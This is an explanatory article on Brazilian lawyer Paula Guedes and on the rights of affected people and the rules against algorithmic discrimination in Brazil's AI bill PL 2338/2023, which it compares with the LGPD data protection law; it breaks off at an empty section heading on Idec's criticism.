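# Paula Guedes on the rights of people affected by AI and on algorithmic discrimination in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

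## Before the bill: Paula Guedes, Brazil's data protection law and the first AI proposals

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. The main proposal is PL 2338/2023, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco filed in May 2023 and the Senate passed in December 2024. In October 2026 the Chamber of Deputies was still debating it, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

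PL 2338/2023 combines risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI, with rights-based regulation, which gives people claims they can enforce against those who build or use AI. Under the bill, these claims belong to the "affected person", meaning anyone affected by an AI system's decision, recommendation or prediction. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects is an affected person, even though she has never used the program. Paula Guedes has argued for a law centered on such people.

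### Guedes and her record

Paula Guedes Fernandes da Silva is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in AI regulation and data protection. In 2023 she was a doctoral researcher in law and AI at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa in Porto and a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation, according to the author's note in Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023), *Temas centrais de regulação de IA*. By August 2025 she was focal point and consultant of the AI working group at Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of 53 Brazilian organisations that includes Data Privacy Brasil. CDR's letter to the Chamber's AI committee, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA, contribuições sobre o rol de direitos* (2025), gives her those titles. An undated CV on the profile site DeepEnrich lists the CDR post as current, starting in August 2023, and adds consultancies for Consumers International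 and ARTIGO 19. The CV is a copy, so it is weak evidence of her current work and less reliable than the letter.

Her small record on the bill consists of one co-written position paper, appearances at Senate hearings and some remarks to the press. In the position paper, Guedes, Bruno Bioni and Marina Garrote compare PL 2338/2023 with foreign laws, bills and non-binding guidelines. They cover risk-based regulation, generative AI and algorithmic impact assessments, which document a system's risks to rights and the measures taken against those risks. The Senate's temporary committee on AI listed her as CDR's speaker, by video link, in its agenda for 2 July 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 18ª Reunião*, 2024). Minutes of the Senate's human rights committee also list her as a participant in a hearing on AI and human rights. On the day of the Senate vote she spoke to the news site Brasil de Fato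 (2024), partly about digital artists who were losing work to AI.

She was also the sole author of a 2022 conference chapter on AI regulation in the European Union, and she wrote a chapter with Sinuhe Cruz on automated decisions under Brazilian data protection law. Other people wrote some of CDR's most detailed publications, including its technical note on the bill, which is by three researchers at LAPIN, a public policy laboratory in the coalition (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023). Guedes has spoken for CDR, but she is not necessarily the source of every argument in its papers.

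### What the data protection law already gave people

The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, regulates how companies and public bodies process personal data. The ANPD, the national data protection authority (renamed an agency in 2025), enforces it. The law does not mention AI as such, but it gave people some protection against automated decisions well before PL 2338/2023.

Non-discrimination is the ninth of the principles that Article 6 sets for all processing. *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (Presidência da República, 2018), the official text, rules out processing "for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes". Read literally, the word "purposes" limits the principle. A lender that sets out to exclude Black applicants plainly violates it. It is harder to say whether another lender does if its scoring formula relies on postcodes and unintentionally turns down the same applicants. PL 2338/2023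 would address this second case by defining indirect discrimination.

Article 20 applies when a controller, the company or public body in charge of the processing, makes a decision solely by automated means that affects the interests of the person whose data it used. This includes decisions that profile someone as a worker, consumer or borrower. The person may ask the controller to review the decision. On request, the controller must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, except for trade and industrial secrets. If the controller withholds information on those grounds, the ANPD may audit the processing for discrimination.

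The power to audit is limited. Under article 20 the ANPD "may" audit, so a person can complain to it but has no right under that article to an audit. The power also depends on the controller refusing to explain its criteria on grounds of secrecy, so it does not apply to a controller that explains them openly, even if they are discriminatory. The person would then have to rely on the general principle in article 6 or on other law.

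Article 4 of the LGPD excludes data processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, and leaves those fields to separate legislation. Police facial recognition is one example. The LGPD also protects only people whose data a controller processes, while the AI bill's "affected person" can be anyone a system affects, even if it doesn't process their data.

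### The loss of the human reviewer

When the LGPD became law in August 2018, article 20 provided for review of automated decisions "by a natural person", meaning a human. A presentation in the files of the Senado Federal describes the article as a form of due process that protects citizens against mistakes in such decisions. The provision for a human reviewer was removed in two steps before the law took effect.

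The first came in December 2018, when the president issued Provisional Measure 869, a decree with immediate legal force that lapses unless Congress turns it into a statute. It removed the words "by a natural person", leaving only a right to request review. When Congress converted the measure into a statute in 2019, it tried to restore the human reviewer through a new third paragraph of article 20. This version was more flexible than the original because a natural person would carry out the review under ANPD rules that took into account the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of its processing.

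President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019. In the veto message, the Presidência da República (2019) objected to requiring human review of "any and every" decision based solely on automated processing. It argued that the requirement would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would interfere with credit risk analysis, reducing the supply of credit to consumers. The economy and science ministries, the comptroller general and the central bank had all advised the veto.

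The worry about cost had some basis, since it would be expensive for a bank that decides millions of loan applications to have an employee review every refusal. But the paragraph required a review only when someone asked for one, and it required the ANPD to consider the size of the organisation. The veto message took little account of either point. It is uncertain how far the ANPD could have eased the requirement for small firms, because the veto came before the agency could write any rules.

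Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. The same day, the state technology company Serpro (2019) pointed out that another machine could now do the review. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person can still demand a review, but the bank can use software to carry it out.

### Article 20 as Guedes and Cruz read it

Guedes took up these problems before she wrote about the AI bill. She and Sinuhe Cruz wrote a chapter in *Para além da proteção de dados* (Bentes, Bioni and colleagues, 2023), a Data Privacy Brasil collection. They survey the legal debate more than they argue for a position, and much of the chapter compares article 20 of Brazil's data protection law with article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

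European law prohibits solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Brazilian law allows such decisions and offers a remedy afterwards, but doesn't guarantee human involvement.

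Guedes and Cruz find the Brazilian rule weaker than the European one in some respects, but not all. Although Article 20 gives people less once they invoke it, it is easier to invoke. It requires only that a decision affect a person's "interests", a lower threshold than the European one, and it applies whatever legal ground the controller had for using the data. They quote the scholars David Hosni and Pedro Martins, who argue that the lower threshold allows people to act before any harm has occurred.

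The phrase "solely automated" causes more trouble, which the chapter illustrates with a loan. A customer applies through internet banking, and software sets the interest rate and grants or refuses the loan. Nobody at the bank intervenes, so article 20 applies. If an algorithm instead calculates only the credit score and sends it to a branch manager, who makes the decision, human involvement is considerable. The customer may then lose her right to a review, even though the score determined the outcome in practice.

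For such mixed cases, Guedes and Cruz draw on European guidance to suggest that the customer could demand a review of the automated part whenever it affects her interests, and of the human part too if the manager's role was not significant. They present this as a defensible reading rather than settled law. When they wrote, the ANPD had issued no specific rules on the point and had set no deadline for reviews. Article 20 contains no deadline either, so they apply the LGPD's general standard for other requests, which is an immediate reply or one within a reasonable time.

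The chapter is evidence of where Guedes's later position came from. She and Cruz found gaps concerning human involvement, partly automated decisions and the practical details of review. A new statute could fill these gaps without waiting for the ANPD.

### PL 21/2020 and the commission of jurists

The first AI bill to pass either house of Congress, PL 21/2020, filled none of these gaps. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed it, and the Chamber approved an amended version on 29 September 2021 under an urgent procedure. It was mainly a list of principles. Azevedo and colleagues criticise it for lacking the defined obligations, governance tools and supervision needed to make rights work in practice. It did not require an algorithmic impact assessment, and it did little to stop discriminatory or excessively dangerous uses.

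Their most concrete objection is to the liability rule in PL 21/2020, which made fault the general standard. An injured person would have to prove the harm, its connection with the AI system, and the fault of the developer or operator. As Azevedo and colleagues point out, even developers often cannot predict or fully explain how such systems behave. The burden of proof would thus fall on the party with the least access to the evidence. A fault standard protects careful developers from paying for accidents they could not have prevented, but PL 21/2020 gave victims no right to information that might have helped them prove fault.

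In February 2022 Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills. Azevedo and colleagues present this as a response to criticism from civil society and other sectors. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur of the later Senate committee on AI, says in his report that the aim was to raise the level of public debate. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the eighteen-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

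The commission consulted far more widely than the Chamber had. Between March and December 2022, according to Senado Federal papers, it held twelve public hearings with 54 speakers, received 103 written submissions and ran an international seminar with another 24 speakers. Its final report was more than nine hundred pages long and contained a draft law, which Pacheco filed largely unchanged as PL 2338/2023. CDR took part in the hearings and consultations, as it had in the debate on PL 21/2020.

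Gomes also reports that the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government, examined the AI bills before Congress and warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation. The court preferred flexible rules that could change with the technology. Bioni and colleagues reject the choice between innovation and rights. They think the question is which kind of innovation a country wants, and that general rules can encourage responsible innovation. This answers the charge that regulation is inherently hostile to technology, but it does not settle whether the burdens of these particular duties would outweigh their benefits.

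### The bill's risk levels

PL 2338/2023 imposes stricter duties on riskier AI systems. Bioni and colleagues describe the scheme as a pyramid. Excessive-risk systems are at the top, and the bill prohibits them. *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a memo by the law firm Campos Thomaz, lists them as subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger themselves, the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability, and illegitimate or disproportionate scoring of citizens by public authorities to decide their access to goods and public policies. High-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring and recruitment, come next. The bill allows them if developers and users meet extra duties. All other systems belong to a residual category with lighter obligations.

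The risk level depends on how the technology is used, not on the technology itself. Brasil de Fato gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when it is used for mass surveillance in public spaces. Because uses change, the bill also sets criteria for adding to the high-risk list. Bioni and colleagues consider this an advantage over a fixed list and note that no other Brazilian bill of the time sorted AI systems this way.

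If every protection depended on a high-risk label, a person harmed by a wrongly labelled system would have no rights to enforce. The bill therefore attaches some rights to all AI systems, and Bioni and colleagues treat this as a sign that risk regulation can strengthen rights instead of weakening them. They are less comfortable with who judges the risk. Under the text that Pacheco filed, the supplier first assesses its own system, although the authority can reclassify it. They warn that risk regulation can be left to technicians alone, and recommend as a model Brazilian environmental law, under which the public can take part in hearings on impact studies and civil society has seats on rule-making bodies.

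## 2023: information, explanation, contestation and human review

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, placed the rights of affected people before the chapter on risk levels. Article 5 lists six rights. Four concern a person's dealings with an automated system: information in advance, an explanation of the result, contestation (a challenge to the result, with a request for review) and human participation. The other two are non-discrimination and privacy. Under article 6, people can enforce all six before administrative authorities or in court, individually or collectively.

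The May 2023 text gives these rights to "affected persons" without defining the term. Azevedo and colleagues recommended a definition covering any individual or group affected, directly or indirectly, by an AI system's decision. Unlike the LGPD, the text has no general exclusion for policing or national defence. Read literally, it would let someone flagged by police software ask for an explanation. It does exempt people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

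### Notice and explanation

Article 7 gives people a right to information before they contract or use a system. They don't have to ask for it, and it applies at every risk level. The information must cover:

- the fact that the interaction or decision is automated;
- what the system does, what kinds of decisions it produces and what they may mean for the person;
- who operates it, and what part humans play in the decision;
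- the categories of personal data involved;
- the measures taken for security, non-discrimination and reliability, including accuracy.

People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must receive notice in the place where the exposure happens.

Azevedo and colleagues point out that the timing rule in article 7 could miss people who have neither contracted nor used a system, such as a customer whose credit a bank profiles or a person whose face a camera scans in a square. They proposed that the duty to inform apply whenever people interact with a system or it processes their personal data. A court might read the article broadly enough to cover these cases, since it begins by giving the right to affected people in general, but the wording is open to dispute.

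The right to an explanation, in article 8, also applies at every risk level, but only on request. It covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, even when the effect on the person is not serious. The explanation must include the system's logic, the main factors behind the particular result, the data and their source, how much the system contributed to the decision, and how the person can contest the result and ask for human intervention. Where "appropriate", it must also include the weight of each criterion as applied to that person.

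The explanation must be free and in language the person can understand. It is due within fifteen days, which can be extended once by another fifteen in complex cases. Article 8 contains no exception for trade secrets. It also doesn't specify who must provide the explanation, which could matter when a bank buys its scores from another company.

### Contestation and human review

Article 9 has a higher threshold. A person can contest a decision, recommendation or prediction, and request its review, only if it has relevant legal effects or significantly affects her interests. She can also have incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data corrected.

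The article also lets people challenge the inferences behind a result on the grounds that the data were unsuitable for the purpose, the method was imprecise or statistically unreliable, or the system did not adequately consider their individual characteristics. The last ground could apply very widely, because any statistical score is based partly on how similar people have behaved, and the bill gives no test of how much individual attention is adequate.

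Under article 10, the same kind of effect entitles a person to request human intervention or review, unless human review is "provably impossible". The operator must then find an effective alternative way to re-examine the decision, taking the person's arguments into account, and must repair any damage. This right to review would largely reverse the 2019 veto, which rested on the cost of human reviewers to business. On a literal reading, a bank could not rely on the exception by showing only that reviewers were expensive. Article 21 separately requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to provide human explanation and review by the competent official, and does not repeat the exception.

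Article 11 requires significant human involvement in the process, and a final decision by a human, when a result would be irreversible or hard to reverse, or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. This applies even if no one requests it.

The bill is vaguer about how a review would work. Articles 9 and 10 set no deadline, and article 10 does not require the reviewer to have any particular training or the power to change the outcome. For high-risk systems, article 20 requires that human supervisors be able to disregard or reverse a result, but it covers general oversight, not individual requests. The bill leaves the procedures to the future AI authority, which would also hear petitions against operators that had failed to resolve a complaint in time.

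### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's online loan application because of an automated credit score. The LGPD already gives her some rights, and the bill would add others.

| What she wants | Under the LGPD alone | With the 2023 bill as well |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before she applies | Information on the purpose, form and duration of the data processing | What the system predicts, its consequences for her and the role of humans |
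| Reasons for the refusal | The criteria and procedures, except for trade secrets | The main factors in her case, her data and their source, and the weight of the criteria where appropriate |
| A deadline for the reasons | None in article 20 | Fifteen days, or thirty in a complex case |
| A review | Yes, but software may carry it out | Review by a person, unless the bank proves this impossible |

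If the explanation shows that the score was based on a debt she has already paid, she can have the record corrected and the refusal reviewed. If the data are accurate, she can still argue that the method is unreliable. Neither law entitles her to the loan, and a human reviewer may refuse her again.

The bill would change more in the case that Guedes and Cruz raised, where a branch manager uses the score to make the decision. The applicant may then have no right to a review under the LGPD, because the decision is not solely automated. The bill does not have that requirement. Since a credit score is a prediction, she could demand an explanation of it under the bill no matter who made the final decision.

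Contesting the score would be harder. The bank could argue that the manager's judgement, not the score, significantly affected her interests. But the explanation must state how much the system contributed, which could give her evidence to answer that argument. The bank's position is weak if managers almost never depart from the score.

The bill is less generous than the LGPD in at least one respect. Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) set out the data protection authority's position in *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*. They note that the LGPD requires only that a decision affect a person's interests, while the bill requires a significant impact or relevant legal effects. Refusal of a small overdraft, for example, might meet the LGPD's test but not the bill's. They also warn of legal uncertainty because the bill does not mention article 20 of the LGPD,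 and they call for a provision to make the two compatible.

Article 44 of the bill partly addresses this concern by preserving rights that exist under other laws. The woman who was refused an overdraft would keep her right to a review under the LGPD, though a human might not conduct it. Article 44 does not specify which authority would interpret the overlapping rights. Machado and colleagues feared that two regulators might issue rules on the same right or both punish the same conduct, and concluded that the ANPD should have the central role. The agency had an interest in that conclusion, but the rights do overlap.

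### Why risk levels were not enough

The 2023 position paper by Bioni and colleagues explains why a law that already sorts systems by risk should also give people rights. It describes the combination as difficult, because risk regulation has often involved deciding how much harm to accept. The paper takes from the law professor Margot Kaminski a division of risk regulation into four models:

- calculating risks and weighing them against benefits;
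- exposing risky projects to public scrutiny;
- directing a regulator's resources to the most dangerous activities;
- leaving companies to manage their own risks.

Risk regulation based on the cost-benefit model can weaken rights. In American health and safety law from the 1960s to the 1980s, regulators multiplied the probability of a harm by its severity and compared the result with the expected benefits. Consumer "safety" came to mean "acceptable risk". A lender could use the same reasoning to defend a scoring system that was accurate for most applicants, treating the wrongful rejection of others as an acceptable risk. An individual right to contest the score lets those people challenge their own rejections, however accurate the system is on average.

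Bioni and colleagues find elements of all four models in PL 2338/2023 and argue that risk classification should reinforce rights rather than make them ineffective. They compare the bill with European data protection law, under which the duties of those who process data vary with risk but the law's principles still apply. Machado and colleagues see the same structure in the LGPD, which protects people even when the processing poses little risk.

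They also want rights to be backed by corresponding duties. A right to an explanation is of little use if the company has kept no record of how its system works. Article 19 therefore requires the suppliers and operators of all AI systems to have internal processes capable of meeting people's rights. For high-risk systems, article 20 adds documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests and technical measures to make results explainable. The European proposal of the time imposed only transparency duties on systems below the high-risk level, so the Brazilian bill was stricter on those systems.

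The paper sorts the rights into two groups. Information, explanation, non-discrimination, privacy and a general right to human participation apply to any interaction with AI. Contestation, human review and the mandatory human decision in article 11 apply only when the effect of a particular result poses a greater risk to the person. Articles 9 to 11 do not mention the high-risk category, so a supplier cannot remove these rights by classifying its system as lower-risk.

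Bioni and colleagues also judge how well a proposal reconciles risk with rights partly by which uses it prohibits or classifies as high-risk. They count four prohibited or restricted practices in the Brazilian bill and eight in the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. By that measure, the Brazilian bill was more cautious about interfering with the market, even though its list of individual rights was extensive.

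The paper compares legal texts and offers no evidence that people would use the rights or win their cases. Bioni sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the bill, so the paper is not a wholly outside assessment. Guedes shares responsibility for the argument, but her own contribution is hard to isolate. An author's note credits Garrote with work on the risk chapter in particular.

Guedes gave a further reason in her own name at a hearing of the Senate's human rights committee on 3 December 2024. She said that a law based on rights as well as risk suited Brazil because its constitution has a broad list of fundamental rights, according to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *Reunião 03/12/2024* (2024). She added that the list is also open because Brazil can incorporate human rights treaties with the status of constitutional amendments. By then she was discussing a revised text, which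 she said contained a list of rights "for now, at least".

Her argument explains why a rights-based law fits the Brazilian legal system, but it doesn't show that Congress must adopt these particular rights. An opponent could argue that the constitution's protection is already so broad that a separate list is unnecessary. But the loan example suggests that a statute can add specific duties that a constitutional right to equality does not, such as requiring a bank to explain a credit score within fifteen days.

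### Systems in the wrong class

Companies have a reason to classify their systems too low, because a high-risk label brings more work and stricter liability. A bank would struggle to avoid the label for credit scoring, which is on the high-risk list. Misclassification is a greater danger for uses that the list does not clearly cover, such as software that prices car insurance.

A customer of that insurer could still ask for an explanation and, if the price significantly affected her interests, contest it and request human review. She could also claim compensation. For systems outside the high-risk class, article 27 presumes that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise, whereas PL 21/2020 would have required her to prove fault.

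She would lose the stricter liability that applies to high-risk systems regardless of fault. The insurer would also not have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment or meet the special duties on logging, testing and explainability, which might have prevented the harm. She might then have a right to an explanation of a system that was not built to be explainable.

Bioni and colleagues mainly reply that classification continues after a system reaches the market. The authority can reclassify a system and order an impact assessment. Suppliers must keep a record of their first assessment and may face penalties if it is fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Fines are generally limited to R$50 million per infraction and, for a private company, to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. Guedes likewise told the Senate hearing that companies would assess themselves first and the authority would check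 them afterwards.

This reply depends on the authority finding the mistake. Article 22 requires companies to notify the authority of high-risk systems, but the bill doesn't require them to do so for systems that a supplier places in a lower class. Public bodies must publish their preliminary assessments at every risk level, but private companies need not. The insurer's customer could complain about her treatment without learning how the company had classified its software.

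Chile's bill, which the position paper also examines, dealt with the problem by requiring a national commission to authorise AI systems before their development or use. That would catch more errors early, but even harmless systems would have to wait for approval. Brazil's approach is cheaper and faster. It also makes the individual rights more important, because a complaint from an affected person may be the first sign that a classification is wrong.

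### Trade secrets and explanation

The LGPD also allows a company to refuse to explain its system on the ground that the details are secret. Article 8 of the bill contains no such exception, but article 20 protects industrial and commercial secrets when it requires companies to provide information about the results of high-risk systems. A bank could argue that this protection limits article 8 as well. A credit applicant could answer that article 8 is a separate right and that Congress would have written the exception into it if it had wanted one. Both readings are plausible, and they would conflict in credit scoring because it is a high-risk use.

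The bank has a legitimate interest in keeping its full scoring formula secret, since competitors could copy it or applicants could manipulate it. But article 8 covers the factors and data in one person's case, which usually reveal much less than the whole formula. The weight of each criterion is more sensitive, and the words "when appropriate" give the bank some room to withhold it.

Azevedo and colleagues are suspicious of companies that describe their systems as "black boxes" too complex to explain. They accept that people sometimes cannot follow how a system reached a particular result, but argue that companies use complexity as an excuse to protect trade secrets and avoid responsibility. Auditors can still examine the training data for missing groups, or test a system from outside. In one Brazilian project, researchers used automated accounts to look for gender bias in the artists that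 music platforms recommended.

Such audits can show that a system treats a group unfairly, even when nobody can reconstruct each decision. They are less useful to the older person in Azevedo and colleagues' example, who wants to know why a system refused him a loan. An audit might find no general bias against older borrowers without explaining his refusal. To get an explanation, he would depend largely on the bank having followed article 20 and built a system whose individual results it could explain.

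## 2023 to 2024: discrimination and the protection of vulnerable groups

A refused loan applicant who asks for an explanation may learn that her postcode counted against her, but not how often the same formula refuses Black and white applicants, because the explanation covers only her case. Discrimination is often visible only in that comparison. The 2023 bill therefore gives affected people a separate right to non-discrimination and requires companies to test high-risk systems for bias, whether or not anyone has complained.

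### The definitions and article 12

Article 4 of the text that Pacheco filed defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose "purpose or effect" is to deny or limit people's equal enjoyment of their rights because of personal characteristics. It names geographic origin, race, colour or ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, socioeconomic class, age, disability, religion and political opinions. The simplest case is deliberate exclusion, which lawyers call direct discrimination. Article 12 uses that term, but the bill never defines it separately. The word "effect" makes the protection broader than the LGPD's non-discrimination principle, which mentions only purposes.

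Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion disadvantages, or could disadvantage, members of a particular group. The rule is exempt if it has a reasonable and legitimate objective or justification in light of the right to equality and other fundamental rights. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

Article 12 gives affected people a right to fair and equal treatment. It prohibits AI systems of any risk level that may lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination, including through neutral criteria that make a vulnerable group's situation worse. But it allows a system to treat people differently for reasons that are "demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate". Bioni and colleagues give racial quotas as an example of what this exception protects.

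The word "demonstrated" appears in article 12 but not in the definition. The word suggests that a company must produce evidence for its reasons, though the article doesn't expressly put the burden of proof on the company. The article's heading also mentions a right to the correction of discriminatory bias, but its text sets no procedure or deadline for correction.

### The Convention behind the definitions

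The definitions come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, Racial Discrimination and Related Forms of Intolerance. Brazil signed the treaty in Guatemala in June 2013 and Congress approved it in February 2021, according to *Decreto nº 10.932, de 10 de janeiro de 2022* (Presidência da República, 2022), which brought it into Brazilian law.

Congress approved the Convention under a special procedure for human rights treaties. A treaty has the rank of a constitutional amendment if three-fifths of the members of each house approve it in two rounds of voting. The Senado Federal's *Estatuto da Igualdade Racial* (2025), an official collection of laws on racial equality, therefore prints the Convention among the constitutional provisions.

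The Convention ranks above an ordinary statute such as PL 2338/2023, so Congress could drop the definitions from the AI bill without abolishing the protection. But someone relying only on the Convention would need to persuade a court to apply a general prohibition to software. The bill would add a supervisory authority, fines and duties to test for bias. Constitutional rank has not been enough in other fields. *Convenção interamericana contra o racismo* (Santos, 2025) describes deep racial inequalities that persist despite Brazil's constitutional guarantees and equality policies.

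### How a postcode can discriminate

Mendes and Mattiuzzo (2019), in *Discriminação Algorítmica*, explain why automated credit scoring can reproduce the prejudices of human staff, which lenders first saw it as a way to avoid. (Mendes was later rapporteur of the commission that drafted the bill.) They call scoring people by group behaviour "statistical discrimination". The software looks for correlations, not causes, and can use one fact as a proxy for another. Even if the programmer has no prejudice, bias can enter through the programmer's assumptions or through data that record an unequal society.

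Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people from two postcode areas, A and B, apply for loans. The lender does not record race. In the past, 15% of borrowers in area A defaulted, compared with 5% in area B. Within each area, Black and white borrowers defaulted at the same rate. The lender's software rejects everyone from area A.

| Invented figures | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
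| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Living in area A, and so refused | 700 | 200 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 595 | 170 |

The software refuses 70% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses 68% of those who are Black and 18% of those who are white. The rule does not include race, but it disadvantages Black applicants because of where they live.

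The lender would then have to justify the rule. Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, and the rule does this, since 5% of the people it accepts will default, compared with 9.5% if the lender accepted everyone. But to avoid 135 defaults, it turns away 765 people who would have repaid. A court would probably ask whether income and payment history could predict defaults about as well without such a large gap. The postcode rule would be hard to defend if they could, but otherwise the lender would have a stronger case.

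The bill sets no numerical threshold for a disadvantage and does not expressly require a company to look for a less harmful method, so two courts could reach different results on the same figures.

### Evidence from Brazil

Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumer association, describes a real case similar to the example, citing a 2022 book chapter by Ramon Vilarino on Serasa Experian, one of the country's main credit bureaus. Serasa's scoring used the first three digits of the postcode, and Idec reports an 83% correlation with the distribution of non-white residents across the postcode regions. Idec calls this the first public documentation of algorithmic racism in Brazilian credit.

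The figure is good evidence that the postcode digits could act as a proxy for race, but it does not mean that 83% of non-white consumers received worse scores. Idec gives no sample size, refusal rates or comparison between people with similar payment records, so the size of the harm is unknown. It also does not discuss what justification Serasa might have offered. The analysis is several years old, and Serasa may have changed its model since.

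The evidence on facial recognition is weaker. Azevedo and colleagues refer to numerous reports of wrongful arrests in Brazil after the technology misidentified someone, but they give no count or error rate. For background they cite *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. The finding was historically important, but those products classified faces by gender and did not search for suspects, so we can't infer from it how often the systems that Brazilian police use today are wrong.

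The bill would let police continuously identify people at a distance in public spaces only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. They could do so only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, find victims or missing people, or respond to a crime in progress. An officer would have to review a match before acting on it.

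Article 21 could also make bias harder to find. It forbids public bodies that use biometric systems to process data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. This prevents a police force from sorting people by race. But an auditor checking whether the system misidentifies Black people more often than others needs to know the race of the people in the test, and might need a separate law to get that information.

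### Guedes's case for a law fitted to Brazil

Guedes also spoke about discrimination at the Senate hearing of 3 December 2024. According to the Senado Federal transcript, she said that AI is already harming people, especially in vulnerable groups, and that the effects are stronger in Brazil because it is a country of the Global South. She pointed to structural discrimination, above all structural racism, which institutions and ordinary practices reproduce even when no individual acts with malice. For this reason, she valued the bill's definition of indirect discrimination, which she noted comes from the Convention. She also welcomed the special protection for children, adolescents and older people.

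The argument is plausible because a credit-scoring system trained on past lending decisions will also learn from the exclusion in those decisions. People with few savings and little access to lawyers may also find it harder to recover from a wrong decision or challenge it. But Guedes gave no figures in her testimony, and the Brazilian evidence above is too limited to show how much greater the harm is in Brazil than elsewhere.

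In their position paper, Guedes, Bioni and Garrote describe a "digital colonialism" in which countries like Brazil supply cheap labour, data and raw materials and then buy the finished technology from a few foreign companies. They therefore argue that Brazil should not copy foreign laws without asking whether they suit a very unequal country. They do welcome foreign provisions that make sense locally, and they count the bill's similarity to other countries' risk rules in its favour.

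They find several such adaptations in the bill besides the definitions. The authority can add a use to the high-risk list if the use could discriminate or affects a specific vulnerable group. Public bodies have extra duties, which the paper defends on the ground that poorer people depend more on the state and have less power against it. For example, a city would have to hold a public consultation and hearing before using a high-risk system to decide who receives a benefit.

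The paper also criticises the bill as too defensive, because it would protect people from harmful systems but do little to help Brazilians build better ones. The authors suggest adding a chapter on public education, training and diverse Brazilian datasets, modelled on the state's duties under the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. As a possible next step, they cite proposals by others to ban racist, sexist and transphobic systems outright, particularly in policing and the courts.

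At the hearing Guedes also raised the question of whether anyone needs the system, which testing for bias can miss. "Not every technology is indispensable and inevitable," she told the senators. The people it will affect can suggest improvements, but they can also say they don't need it. A facial recognition system might become equally accurate for every racial group and still be unwelcome in the neighbourhood where the police install it.

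### What an impact assessment should contain

Guedes singled out algorithmic impact assessment among the duties for high-risk systems. Under the 2023 text, a functionally independent team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge would carry out the assessment and estimate how likely and how serious each risk is. The team would also have to document tests for discriminatory effects. In the loan example, it could compare refusal rates across groups, which no single applicant can do. The team would update the assessment throughout the system's life.

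Bioni and colleagues argue that an assessment is useful only if the law sets minimum requirements for it. They ask that assessments be published, involve affected groups, and consider social as well as individual rights.

Article 26 makes the conclusions of every assessment public, subject to trade secrets, so outsiders can check a company's account of its own risks. The published conclusions must cover the system's purpose and context, the measures taken, the remaining risk and any participation by affected groups. Neither the LGPD nor the GDPR requires the equivalent assessment to be published, and the European Parliament's version of the AI Act required only a summary, and only from public authorities and the largest platforms. The Brazilian rule is broader, but its list of minimum contents omits the results of discrimination tests, so a lender might comply without publishing refusal rates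 by race.

The paper's discussion of participation borrows the disability movement's phrase "nothing about us without us". Affected people may notice harms that engineers overlook, but they need access to the preliminary documents to do so. The paper cites three conditions for meaningful participation: a shared purpose, a fair and open process, and a visible influence on the outcome.

The bill only partly meets this demand. It requires public consultation when a company updates an assessment, but lets the authority decide whether affected groups take part in the first one. By the time of an update, a private system may already be in use, which is too late for Guedes's question of whether it is needed. Public bodies must consult before they use a system. They must also stop using a high-risk system if they cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in the assessment, but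 public opposition alone does not require them to stop.

Small companies might struggle to organise earlier participation, and well-funded associations could speak in place of the people most affected. The European Parliament's text gave representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond and exempted small and medium-sized companies. The Brazilian bill would let the authority adjust participation to the risk and the organisation's size, which is flexible but guarantees little participation.

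Bioni and colleagues' main criticism is that the bill's assessment criteria do not expressly include collective social rights, such as those to work and a healthy environment, which UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does include. Assessments tend to focus on harm to identifiable individuals, such as a rejected borrower, but some harms affect a group or the public, as when software speeds up work across a warehouse or a polluted river affects everyone nearby. The paper mentions poorly paid data labelling and illegal mining for the minerals in chips, both of which happen long before a system makes a decision about anyone.

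The bill partly addresses the omitted harms. It names labour rights and environmental protection among its foundations, allows collective lawsuits and provides compensation for collective damage. Its list of assessment criteria is only a minimum, so a company could include these harms voluntarily. But companies have little reason to do so, and an express duty would make it easier for the authority to reject an assessment that left these harms out.

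### Idec's criticism of the revised text

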